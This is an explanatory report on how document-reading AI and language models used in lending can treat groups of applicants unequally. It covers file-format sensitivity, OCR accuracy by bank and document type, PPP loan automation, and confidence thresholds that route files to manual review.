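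Identity papers may have a closer connection with nationality. *PolyOCR-Venus* compared how accurately models extracted fields from identity cards and international passports, using the F1 score:

| Model | Identity cards | Passports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.3% | 98.6% |
| PolyOCR-9B | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 98.9% | 56.2% |
| HunyuanOCR | 99.4% | 31.3% |

The identity cards are presumably Chinese, since the same test includes certificates from China's education system. A Chinese bank that used HunyuanOCR could therefore read its Chinese customers' cards almost perfectly and make many mistakes with foreign customers' passports. Some of the low scores may reflect missing or wrongly labelled fields rather than misread letters, but any of these errors would leave a foreign customer with a faulty record. GPT-5.6-Sol did slightly better on passports than on cards, so the bank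 could avoid most of the problem by choosing a different model.

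## One record in four file formats

Software can give different results for the same document even when there is no image to read. When a bank's customers download their transactions as a data file, every character is already text, but the arrangement of that text can still affect a language model's answer.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, tested this with four formats:

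| Format | How it might show a cardholder's details |
|---|---|
| TXT (plain text) | The cardholder is 50 years old and married. |
| Markdown (text with simple layout marks) | A list with "Age: 50" on one line and "Marital status: married" on the next |
| JSON (named values) | {"age": 50, "marital_status": "married"} |
| CSV (a table with commas between cells) | "age,marital_status" on one line and "50,married" on the next |

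The researchers uploaded each record to document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba with the same instructions. The language model both read the file and made the decision, so the study doesn't show how often a format causes the model to extract a field incorrectly.

### Testing without an answer key

Testing software usually requires knowing the right answers. Metamorphic testing can find errors without them, by changing the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network of two-way links. The answer is hard to check in a large network, but the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. If the program returns two different distances, at least one is wrong.

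Changing a record's format should not change the decision. If it does, the test has found a problem but doesn't show which decision was right. Software that refuses everyone would pass the test, because its decision is the same in every format.

Tests of this kind can also raise false alarms. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three older language models, which used changes such as paraphrasing the input. On average, 18% of the tests failed, but when his group checked 937 failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults. False alarms can occur because a paraphrase changes the meaning or because two different answers are both acceptable. Format changes should cause fewer false alarms because the facts stay the same. Two software engineering experts checked 20 sets of converted files for Zhang and colleagues and found the same content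 in every version. Auditors can use the same method to test whether changing a name affects the result.

### Results from 48,000 runs

The researchers used 250 records from each of four datasets. MedQA contains questions from US medical licensing exams, and Construct contains records they assembled from demographic and healthcare data. For DiscrimEval, the services had to make decisions about people with different demographic characteristics. For the credit-card data, from a bank in Taiwan, they had to predict who would default. Each service processed each record three times in each format, for a total of 48,000 runs.

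A record could fail three tests:

- **Same decision:** at least one format led to a different decision from the others.
- **Same evidence:** the facts that the service cited for its decision differed too much between formats. The researchers sorted the facts into categories, such as age or symptom, and divided the number of categories that two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. A result below 0.3 was a failure.
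- **Same stability:** the three runs agreed with each other in one format but not in another. A record with varying answers in every format would pass.

The table shows the share of records that failed each test, averaged over the four services:

| Dataset | Decision | Evidence | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.42% | 16.43% | 51.94% |
| Construct | 38.17% | 20.03% | 54.80% |
| DiscrimEval | 14.97% | 35.52% | 17.10% |
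| Credit card | 61.77% | 28.60% | 57.50% |
| Average | 41.33% | 25.14% | 45.33% |

On the credit-card data, decisions differed for 25.47% of records with Anthropic's service, 52.93% with OpenAI's, 77.07% with Alibaba's and 91.60% with Google's.

A record fails if even one format produces a different answer, so any two formats can disagree less often than the 41.33% average. On MedQA, switching from TXT to Markdown changed between 1.9% and 6.7% of answers, depending on the service, while switching from TXT to CSV changed between 14.2% and 74.3%. With Alibaba's service, however, switching to JSON changed more answers (33.2%) than switching to CSV (20.1%).

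The average also includes ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers measured but did not subtract. CSV sometimes increased this variation. On Construct, OpenAI's service gave the same answer in all three runs for over 95% of records in each of the other formats, but only 14% in CSV.

### How much accuracy fell

On Construct, average accuracy was 93.05% with TXT and 67.92% with CSV. The paper's abstract gives the largest fall in accuracy as 53.63%, but the main text gives 56.00%. The main text's figure is the better one to use because it matches the detailed results for Alibaba's service on Construct, where accuracy was 56 percentage points lower with CSV than with TXT. The abstract's figure doesn't match any of the published comparisons between formats. Exactly 56% of the service's answers changed, so every change was from right to wrong.

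Two file formats can produce similar accuracy but different decisions in many cases. On MedQA, Anthropic's service was right 55.43% of the time with Markdown and 57.16% with JSON, but its answers differed between the two formats on 16.14% of the questions. A lender who compared only overall accuracy would miss most of these changes.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only for MedQA and Construct, so their credit-card results show that predictions differed between formats, but not which format led to the most accurate predictions of default.

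### A cardholder with two predictions

One credit-card record described a 50-year-old married man whose account had been inactive for five months and who had paid late once in six months. With the Markdown file, Google's service predicted that he would default and reported 80% confidence. Its stated reasons were the late payment and the balance he carried over. With the JSON file, it predicted that he would not default and reported 95% confidence. Its stated reasons were his age, sex and marital status, and it described the record as having "only one late payment".

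The researchers argue that the format shifted the model's attention from his finances to his demographic details. They may be right, but the facts a model cites don't fully show how it reached its answer. His case also doesn't seem typical of Google's results. Decisions differed for 91.60% of the credit-card records, but the evidence differed enough to fail the test for only 14.40%. So for at least three-quarters of the cardholders, the decision changed while the categories of evidence stayed fairly similar.

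The JSON answer was better for this applicant, even though it cited details that arguably shouldn't matter. A lender using a fixed rule could leave age, sex and marital status out of the fields. But it would still have a problem if the format changed the number of late payments the software extracted.

### The Format Disparity Score

To find out whether formats affect groups differently, the researchers divided people by two characteristics at a time, such as age and job. They calculated the share of "yes" decisions in each subgroup and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. The Format Disparity Score compares this gap with the gaps in the other formats:

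score = (gap in this format − average gap across formats) ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps + a tiny constant)

The constant prevents division by zero. The score shows which format has the widest gap, but not how wide that gap is. Suppose the gap is 2 percentage points in three formats and 3 points in CSV. The average is 2.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and CSV scores 0.75 / 0.43, or 1.73. If the CSV gap were 50 points instead, the average would be 14 and the standard deviation 20.8, but CSV would still score 1.73.

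With *n* formats, the highest possible score is √(*n* − 1), which a format reaches when it differs from all the others and they are identical. The maximum for four formats is therefore 1.73, but Zhang and colleagues report scores of up to 2.00 for age and job on Construct, where CSV produced a gap between subgroups and the other formats produced none. A score of 2.00 is exactly the maximum for five formats. The researchers had considered Excel files as a fifth format but excluded them because Google's service couldn't parse them. The 2.00 may come from an earlier calculation that included Excel, although the paper doesn't explain it. The other common formula for standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1, can't account for the score because it lowers the maximum for four formats to 1.5.

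Either way, a score of 2.00 could represent a gap of one percentage point or fifty. Dividing 250 records by two characteristics may also leave only a few people in some subgroups, and one changed answer in a subgroup of five moves its share by 20 points. A lender would learn more from the gaps themselves and the size of each subgroup.

CSV often had the highest score, but TXT scored highest for gender and status on DiscrimEval. A lender that chose TXT because it was more accurate could therefore end up with a wider gap between some groups.

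### Loan records written as text

Format can also matter after extraction, if a lender gives the fields to a language model instead of a fixed rule. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues tested this in *Accept or Deny?* (2025) with about 3,000 loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They wrote the same fields in several ways, including JSON, web-page code and ordinary sentences, and asked ten openly available models to judge each applicant.

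Two of the more sentence-like formats sometimes produced higher accuracy but also wider gaps between men and women. No format was best for every model and country. With JSON, none of the models did better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and many gave nearly everyone the same answer. The models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, are now old.

Adding a few example decisions to the instructions made the models more accurate but not reliably fairer. On average, accuracy differed modestly between formats. With eight examples, approval rates for qualified men and qualified women differed by more than 10 percentage points for some formats on the Ghanaian data.

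The gender gaps are hard to interpret because the researchers set aside only a fifth of the records for testing. A program that guessed at random had a gap of 38 points on the German data and 35 points on the US data, while the largest gap for any language model using JSON was 17 points. Some of the differences between formats may be due to chance. An additional analysis, which the researchers call inconclusive, suggested that the loan's ID number influenced most of the decisions on the US data, even though it should have no bearing on repayment.

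Azime and colleagues advise lenders to keep a well-tested statistical model for comparison and to test language models with several formats before and after they start using them.

### Why voting barely helped

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on MedQA and Construct. The first was to run the same file three times and take the majority decision. The second was to convert every file to the format that had worked best for that service and dataset. Voting reduced the share of records with different decisions by an average of 7.08 percentage points, and conversion reduced it by 44.21 points.

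The comparison makes conversion look better than it is. Once all four versions of a record are in the same format, they are essentially the same file, so there is little to make the decisions differ. Converting everything to CSV would also have made the decisions agree, but it would have lowered accuracy for many people. Better evidence for conversion comes from OpenAI's service on Construct, where converting CSV files to Markdown raised accuracy from 69.93% to 98.67%.

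Voting works when errors are occasional and independent. If each run has a chance *p* of being wrong, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

With *p* at 10%, voting lowers the error rate to 2.8%. With *p* at 60%, it raises the error rate to 64.8%, because the wrong answer usually wins. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the same problem on hard science questions, where more runs reinforce a model's most likely answer even when it is wrong.

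The results on Construct roughly fit this formula, since voting helped when the wrong answer was in the minority. OpenAI's service was wrong about 30% of the time with CSV, and voting reduced its disagreements between formats from 29.47% to 15.74%. Alibaba's service was wrong at least 56% of the time with CSV, and voting increased its disagreements by 1.6 points.

Voting across repeated runs can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used language models to predict people's votes, found that Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error rate for the worst-served group.

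Models that reason before answering may make voting even less useful. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The overall harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer questions where voting could make a difference.

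The best format differed between services, so a lender that converts files would have to test its own software and repeat the test after an update. It should also convert files with ordinary code rather than a language model, because code can move each value without rewriting it. IT Brew reports on a Microsoft Research test in which language models repeatedly edited and transformed files, and even leading models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 corrupted data about a quarter of the time. Those tests involved up to 20 steps, though, and a format conversion needs only one. Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether conversion reduced the gaps between groups.

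### Newer models and fixed rules

The four services used GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June (Google, 2026), so a lender can no longer use the model that produced the 91.60% result.

Some evidence suggests that format matters less to stronger models. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, gave 11 models descriptions of a database in four formats, including JSON and Markdown, and asked them to write queries. Across the models, format made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. For five of the six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the gap between the best and worst formats was between 1.6 and 5.4 percentage points. With only 100 questions, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance. The gap was 12.2 points for the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Zhang and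 colleagues also tested, and up to 20.1 points for the openly available models.

But McMillan did not test CSV, the format that caused the most trouble in the four-format study. He also found that format affected how models interpreted ambiguous questions. A customer's state, for example, could mean the state in their home address or in the address used for the purchase. With Markdown, 72% of the models chose one of these meanings, compared with 33% with YAML, another text format. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, handled such questions correctly in every format. A lender could have a similar problem with a field called "income" if its instructions don't specify whether that means income before or after tax.

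For a lender with a fixed rule, CSV could even be the safest format. Ordinary code can add up deposits without a language model once someone has specified the column. The lender might still need a model for PDFs, a format Zhang and colleagues did not test. Applicants whose banks offer only PDFs would then face a risk of misreading that applicants with CSV files avoid.

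## Small-business records and automated pandemic lending

The records applicants can send also depend on how they earn a living. An employee has pay stubs and a W-2, but a self-employed hairdresser may have only a bank statement that mixes customers' payments with refunds and birthday money from her parents.

Software can read every line of a business owner's bank statement correctly and still understate her income if it mistakes a customer's payment for a gift. If she spends some of her customers' cash on supplies before depositing the rest, the statement itself will show less than she earned. A delivery driver may have weekly payouts from three apps and no pay stub. A builder's invoice may cover part of a job and show several totals. A small bank's statements may have a layout that the software's developers never tested.

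These differences could affect racial groups unequally. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), the US government's pandemic loan programme for small businesses. The borrowers differed by the race of the owner:

| Share of businesses that | Black-owned | White-owned |
|---|---|---|
| Were sole proprietorships | 38.4% | 18.8% |
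| Had employees | 21.0% | 67.6% |
| Provided personal or laundry services | 15.6% | 4.0% |

The researchers also had bank statements for about 168,000 of the borrowers. The median Black-owned business took in $11,636 a month, and the median White-owned business took in $87,949. If the hypothetical lender with the $10,000 minimum missed a $2,000 deposit from each business's statement, it would refuse the Black-owned business and approve the White-owned one.

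Errors from unusual bank statement layouts might not follow the same pattern. Small and medium-sized banks held the checking accounts of 32.7% of the White-owned businesses and 16.5% of the Black-owned ones, so software that misread smaller banks' statements could harm White owners more often. Black-owned businesses more often used institutions outside the main bank categories (17.2% versus 7.2%), presumably including credit unions. All of these businesses had sought credit through online lenders, so they may not be typical.

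### Error rates by document and bank

Layout can greatly affect extraction accuracy even when documents contain much the same information. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tested two older models on 2,400 artificial Spanish invoices in six layouts. Without examples to follow, 86.9% of the values Gemini 1.5 Pro returned were correct on the easiest layout and 77.7% on the hardest. For Mistral-small, the figures were 83.0% and 68.7%. The easiest layout was a simple table, while the hardest had dense columns that the researchers' software scrambled when it converted the PDFs to text for the models.

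Giving the models three worked examples made them much more accurate. Even on layouts quite different from the examples, Gemini extracted 95.2% of values correctly and Mistral 91.5%. An older machine-learning program's accuracy had fallen from 91.9% on layouts it was trained on to 67.2% on a new one. The program and the language models were tested on different new layouts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that language models could serve businesses with unusual paperwork better than the software they replace.

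For bank statements, Ng and colleagues measured how well software found the rows of the transaction table at Malaysia's six largest banks. The scores are F1, out of 100:

| System | CIMB | RHB | Maybank | Public Bank | Hong Leong | AmBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPStructureV3 (general document reader) | 10 | 23 | 14 | 71 | 81 | 92 |
| docTR and GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 100 | 93 | 89 | 85 | 99 |
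| docTR and GPT-4.1 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Surya, docTR and GPT-5-mini | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The first system served CIMB's customers worst, the second Hong Leong's and the third Public Bank's. A lender therefore can't rely on somebody else's test to work out which applicants are at risk. The best of these systems nearly eliminated the differences between banks, although the test had only about ten statements per bank.

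The researchers also tried a Microsoft model designed for US bank statements. It read the account number correctly on every statement from AmBank, Hong Leong and RHB, but on only four of seven from CIMB. Software built around large banks' statements could similarly misread those from small banks, but the study included no small banks.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of models that read checks, has the same limitation. It uses checks from Chase, Citi and Bank of America and reports accuracy by field and by document, not by type of business. None of these tests gives error rates by the business owner's race, sex or national origin, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such figures. The tests also leave out receipts, tax forms and records of gig work.

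A little evidence about who sends hard-to-read documents comes from car loans. Gonzalez reports in *Loan document quality decline among seniors and African Americans* that older applicants were 1.4 times as likely as others to upload poor-quality documents, and African Americans 1.1 times as likely. She works for Informed.IQ, which sells document-checking software, and her column doesn't give the number of applicants or define poor quality. She suggests that older people may have trouble with the technology, or may live on pensions and have no pay stubs to send, in which case software that reads blurred documents better wouldn't help.

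### Absent fields and misread fields

*Fairness and non-discrimination*, from Bizzi, a Vietnamese company that sells invoice-reading software, describes an audit that compares customers by size, industry, region and language. If small firms' invoices need manual handling more often because they leave out optional fields, Bizzi discloses the difference but doesn't treat it as bias. If the software makes more mistakes on fields that are present, Bizzi counts this as bias and says it holds back the new version.

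Suppose an auditor checks for a tax number on 100 invoices from sole traders and 100 from companies. All the companies' invoices have one, and the software reads 95 correctly. Only 80 of the sole traders' invoices have one, and the software reads 76 correctly. The software is equally accurate for both groups, reading 95% of the printed numbers correctly. But the lender gets a correct number from 95% of the companies' invoices and only 76% of the sole traders', because 20 of the sole traders' invoices have no number.

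If software misreads a field, its developer can retrain it, but if applicants lack a document, the lender has to accept another one. A gap caused by absent fields can still do harm. If a lender requires pay stubs and its decision rule treats a blank as zero, it will refuse a delivery driver who has no pay stubs but whose bank statements show plenty of income. The field error rate would be zero, since the software was right to leave the field blank. The lender's rule would have caused the refusal, and Bizzi could reasonably say that its software didn't.

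A model may also fill in a field that should be blank. In the test on electricity invoices, Mistral-small returned a value for nearly every field and got more of them wrong than Gemini did. Gómez and Sánchez attribute this to the model inventing values for absent fields. However, they scored only the fields that each layout was supposed to contain, so many of the errors may have been misreadings. An auditor would need to score absent fields separately to distinguish invented values from misread ones.

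Bizzi holds back a new version if accuracy for any type of customer is below 95% of accuracy for the best-served type. This rule still allows large differences in error rates. If accuracy is 99% for large companies, a version with 94.05% accuracy for small ones would pass, even though their error rate would be 5.95%, almost six times the large companies' 1%. Bizzi gives an illustrative example with 99% accuracy overall and 92% for small businesses, but it publishes no results from its audits.

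### Automation and Black-owned businesses in the PPP

The strongest evidence that automation can help disadvantaged applicants comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP). Between April 2020 and May 2021, private lenders made 11.8 million PPP loans worth $799 billion. The government fully guaranteed the loans and set each one at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll, so lenders had little reason to judge credit risk or rely on noisy credit scores. But many lenders had far more applications than their staff could handle, and they could largely choose which ones to process.

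Howell and colleagues analysed 4.18 million first loans made before the government began to favour small firms in February 2021. They estimated each owner's race from name, location and industry. In a sample they set aside for checking, 84% of the owners they classified as Black identified as Black.

Black-owned businesses received 3.3% of small banks' loans, 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 26.5% of loans from fintechs, the online lenders with the most automated systems. Fintechs made 17.4% of all loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses. Overall, Black-owned businesses were 39.7 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from a fintech. Among firms with the same postal code, industry and legal form that got loans of similar size in the same week, the difference was 12.1 points.

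Fintechs differ from banks in other ways, so the researchers also followed 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated during the programme. Many hired the software company Biz2Credit. Customers still applied through the bank's own website, but Biz2Credit's software now processed their tax filings, checked for fraud and made the decision.

On average, the share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned businesses rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because more Black-owned businesses got loans later in the programme. The share rose 6.0 points more than at similar banks that didn't automate, or 4.3 points more after adjusting for the size, location and type of business. The two groups had followed similar trends in the three months before automation.

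These figures cover only businesses that got loans, so they could partly reflect who applied. Lendio, an online loan marketplace, provided a way to check. It forwarded 278,404 completed applications to lenders that the applicants hadn't chosen. According to its executives, the choice of lender was random once they had accounted for loan size, location and the lender's capacity. The table compares Black-owned businesses with otherwise similar ones:

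| Where Lendio sent the application | Chance of a loan from that lender | Chance of getting no PPP loan at all |
|---|---|---|
| Fintechs only | No difference | 0.6 points higher |
| Conventional lenders only | 3.9 points lower | 5.8 points higher |
| Small banks only | 5.6 points lower | 6.8 points higher |

Fintechs weren't simply more lenient, since they made loans to a slightly smaller share of the applicants sent to them than conventional lenders did.

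### Human processing as the comparison

An audit that compares software only with perfect reading can miss this benefit. Suppose a lender's staff never misread a document but have time for only some applications. They get to 70% of the qualified applications from group A and 50% of those from group B. The lender then buys software that processes everything but wrongly refuses 2% of qualified applicants in group A and 12% in group B, as in the first example. If *s* is the share of qualified applications that the lender processes and *f* is the false denial rate, the share it approves is *s*(1 − *f*):

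- **Staff:** 70% of group A and 50% of group B
- **Software:** 98% of group A and 88% of group B

The gap falls from 20 points to 10, even though the software makes more mistakes with group B. But the benefit depends on how unequal the human process was. If the staff had processed every application, the same software would have created a gap.

Howell and colleagues found three likely sources of that inequality in the PPP. The first was cost, because lenders earned a fee of only 5% on loans up to $350,000, or about $744 on the median loan to a Black-owned business and $1,185 on the median loan to a White-owned one. A lender with a slow manual process had more reason to set small loans aside. The second was location, because banks tended to serve businesses near their branches, while fintechs took applications from anywhere.

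The third was discrimination. Automation increased lending to Black-owned businesses by about 20% more in places that scored one standard deviation higher on a test of implicit racial bias. All six measures of local racial hostility showed the same pattern, though it was not statistically significant for two. This fits the idea that staff had been passing over Black applicants, since automation would then make the most difference where prejudice was strongest.

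Automated reading may even have helped businesses with informal records. The researchers spoke with executives at the online lender Kabbage and with federal small-business officials, and report that fintechs had invested in software that could process handwritten payroll slips. This gave the fintechs an advantage in industries with less formal accounts, where more of the businesses are Black-owned.

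But the study didn't measure extraction errors. The banks automated most of the loan process at once, so the results don't show how much document reading contributed. The study found no racial gap at fintechs, but that doesn't rule out unequal misreading, because it compared businesses of the same legal form and industry. If software misread sole proprietors' records more often, it would harm Black owners disproportionately, but a comparison of Black and White sole proprietors wouldn't show it.

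An ordinary lender that eventually processes every application may also gain less from automation than a bank overwhelmed by PPP requests, and it has to judge whether borrowers will repay. One of the researchers, David Snitkof, works for Ocrolus, the document-digitising company that supplied the bank statements. The tests of the 20 banks and the Lendio applications didn't depend on that data.

### Case notes and housing placements

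Language models can also use information that a fixed set of fields leaves out. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) studied 471 clients of a homelessness charity. Llama models had to predict the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing. The models received a record of each client's details, sometimes with a language model's summary of outreach workers' notes.

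To measure fairness, the researchers took the clients who really reached each level and calculated how often the model predicted it correctly, for each race or gender and for everyone. The mean opportunity gap is the average difference between a group's rate and the overall rate:

| Model | Accuracy without summaries | Accuracy with summaries | Mean gap without summaries | Mean gap with summaries |
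|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, trained on the charity's data | 70.2% | 68.6% | 0.071 | 0.021 |
| Larger model, no extra training | 23.2% | 30.8% | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| Smaller model, no extra training | 33.1% | 47.0% | 0.028 | 0.044 |

In the trained model, the summaries cut the mean gap by about 70% with little loss of accuracy. A random forest, a standard statistical method, had a mean gap of 0.071 and an accuracy of 61.2% using only the fixed fields. The reduction in the trained model suggests that notes could help people whose circumstances don't fit a form, such as a self-employed applicant who explains an irregular income in a letter. But the summaries widened the gap in both models without extra training.

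The test set was also small, with about 71 people, or 15% of the clients. The data had roughly four men for every woman, so about 14 of the 71 would be women, spread over four housing levels. If four of them reached a particular level, one changed prediction would move the women's rate for that level by 25 percentage points.

The gaps also changed with the instructions. When Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou told the trained model which field was the most informative, its accuracy with summaries stayed at 68.6%, but the mean gap rose from 0.021 to 0.060 and the largest from 0.097 to 0.470.

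## Low-confidence documents and the manual review queue

A lender that knows its software misreads some documents can have a person check the doubtful ones. The software gives each extracted field a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score meets a set threshold, the field goes straight to the decision rule. Otherwise the file goes to a queue for manual review. The insurance-claims prototype in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), for example, has a default threshold of 0.7.

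Manual review misses wrong values that have high confidence scores, and it delays applicants when correct values have low scores. Either failure can affect one group more than another.

### How software scores a field

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives a simple example in which software extracts a total of €1,234.56 from a claim document. An extracted figure scores 0.30 if it appears exactly in the document's text, 0.40 if it follows the label "Total Due:", 0.15 if it is a valid amount of money, and 0.15 if it is in a plausible range. This total passes all four checks and scores 1.00.

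The software read the $4,310 on the pay stub as $4,130. If it checks that value against a separate OCR reading that has the right number, the value fails the first two checks and scores 0.30. But if the model worked from OCR text that already contained the mistake, and the software checks against the same text, the wrong value scores 1.00.

Many systems rely on the model's own signals instead: the probability it assigned to the characters it wrote, the confidence it reports, or how often it repeats an answer. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested these signals on invoice fields, about 27% of which GPT-4o got wrong. Depending on the signal, a correct value scored higher than a wrong one only 69% to 74% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, nearly every field passed. A score that combined 40 signals, including image sharpness and OCR confidence, ranked the correct value higher 93% of the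 time.

Kumar's test had only 267 fields and used an old model, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of fields a bank could accept without review while keeping errors to at most 10% of the accepted values. Using the models' own signals, the bank could accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields. Using a combined score that also drew on the page layout, OCR and a second model, it could accept between 49% and 72%.

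The researchers, who work for the Singapore bank OCBC, also give examples of errors with high confidence scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite confused the sender of a document with the customer, with 95% confidence, and returned the date of printing as the date of issue, with 94% confidence. The combined score gave these values 0.15 and 0.08, so a reviewer would have seen them. A model that replaces a rare surname with a common one could assign its error equally high confidence.

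### What an error limit promises

A 10% limit on errors among accepted values is loose for a loan file, yet easy to exceed. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested ways of setting the acceptance threshold on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Using the same fields to build the score and choose the threshold left 12.7% of accepted values wrong, and the error rate exceeded the limit in 95% of trials. A sounder method accepted about 32% of fields with an average error rate of 9.6%, though the rate still exceeded 10% in nearly half of the trials. The strictest guarantee, which accounted for errors clustering within documents, allowed the software to accept only 6% of fields.

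These results may be too pessimistic. Gurram's automatic marking counted 49% of all fields as correct, but three people who checked a sample of the accepted values found that 1.3% were wrong.

Accepted fields can meet a limit on the error rate even when one group's error rate is higher than another's, because the limit applies to all accepted fields together. Suppose 90% of accepted fields come from group A and 10% from group B. If 8% of group A's fields and 28% of group B's are wrong, the overall error rate is 10% (0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28%).

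### Unfamiliar documents

Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, trained a confidence score on invoices and other business documents, then used it on two kinds of form it had not seen. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and the threshold was 0.90 throughout:

| Documents | All values that were right | Share of fields accepted | Accepted values that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
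| Familiar business documents | 60.0% | 45% | 94.5% |
| Notices from large shareholders | 77.2% | 34% | 81.9% |
| Foreign-agent filings | 86.4% | 16% | 97.7% |

On the shareholder notices, the threshold did little to remove errors, and almost one in five accepted values was wrong. On the foreign-agent filings, it let few errors through but sent 84% of the fields to review, and about five in six of those were correct. A lender could therefore have either problem with an unfamiliar type of document, and would have to check some by hand to find out which.

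Harikrishnan and colleagues conclude that "thresholds do not transfer" between kinds of document. Labeling about 120 fields from a new form greatly improved the score for whether the software had found the right place on the page. A lender could afford to label that many fields for each common type of document, but perhaps not for every small credit union's statement.

The score from Jin and colleagues depends heavily on whether the software has seen similar layouts, so a statement with a rare layout can go to review even if the software read it perfectly. The researchers consider this a mild limitation, because a bank sees the same layouts repeatedly and a new one soon becomes familiar. They describe a correct value sent to review as "only a small efficiency cost", which is true for the bank but not necessarily for the customer.

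Rare layouts may also never get their own template. The insurance prototype reads unrecognised documents with a general template, which is less accurate. Its developers recommend a special template once a new format exceeds 5% of volume, so a format that 4% of applicants use would never qualify.

### Abstention and accuracy gaps

Researchers call it selective classification when a model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that this can widen gaps in accuracy. They used five datasets in which a misleading cue often goes with the right answer, and defined each group by a combination of the answer and the cue:

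| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy for the worst-served group as abstentions increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Medical support device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
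| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negative words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the model abstained on half of the examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

The explanation uses the margin *m*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold *τ*, accuracy on the answers the model gives is

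P(*m* ≥ *τ*) ÷ [P(*m* ≥ *τ*) + P(*m* ≤ −*τ*)].

If the margins have a symmetric bell shape, raising the threshold improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and worsens it for one that starts below. Suppose three invented groups have bell-shaped margins with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is also 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy with abstaining | Share answered |
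|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% |

Abstaining helped every group when Jones and colleagues first trained the models to do well on the worst-served group, so that accuracy was similar across groups before any abstentions. This method requires knowing each person's group during training, and lenders often don't have that information.

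The models in that study are now old, none of the tasks involved extraction, and the researchers chose datasets with known misleading cues. Software usually reads well over half of fields correctly, so a wider gap seems more likely than a fall in accuracy. But GPT-4o read only 3 of 12 less common handwritten surnames correctly, so accuracy on some fields may be below 50% for some people. The 2026 studies of extraction confidence did not compare groups of people.

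Abstention rates can be similar across one attribute and differ across another. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports that models of school pupils' learning abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender. By school year, the rate was 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. A lender that found equal review rates for men and women could still have unequal rates by age or national origin.

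### Applicants who give up

Suppose 5% of group A's files and 20% of group B's go to manual review, and 10% of the applicants in the queue give up. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender loses 5 from group A and 20 from group B without refusing them. If it approves 60% of those who remain in each group, an auditor who counts only completed applications will find an adverse impact ratio of 1.

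Small differences in how often fields are flagged can cause large differences in how many files are reviewed. If each file has forty fields, fields are flagged independently for low scores, and one flag sends a file to review, then flagging 0.13% of fields sends about 5% of files to the queue, and flagging 0.56% sends about 20%.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a neutral uncertainty threshold could amount to indirect discrimination under UK law if it more often sends some groups into a slower and less consistent process. The lender would then have to show that the threshold was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The paper analyses uncertain predictions of whether borrowers will repay, but its argument about delay seems to apply equally to uncertain document readings.

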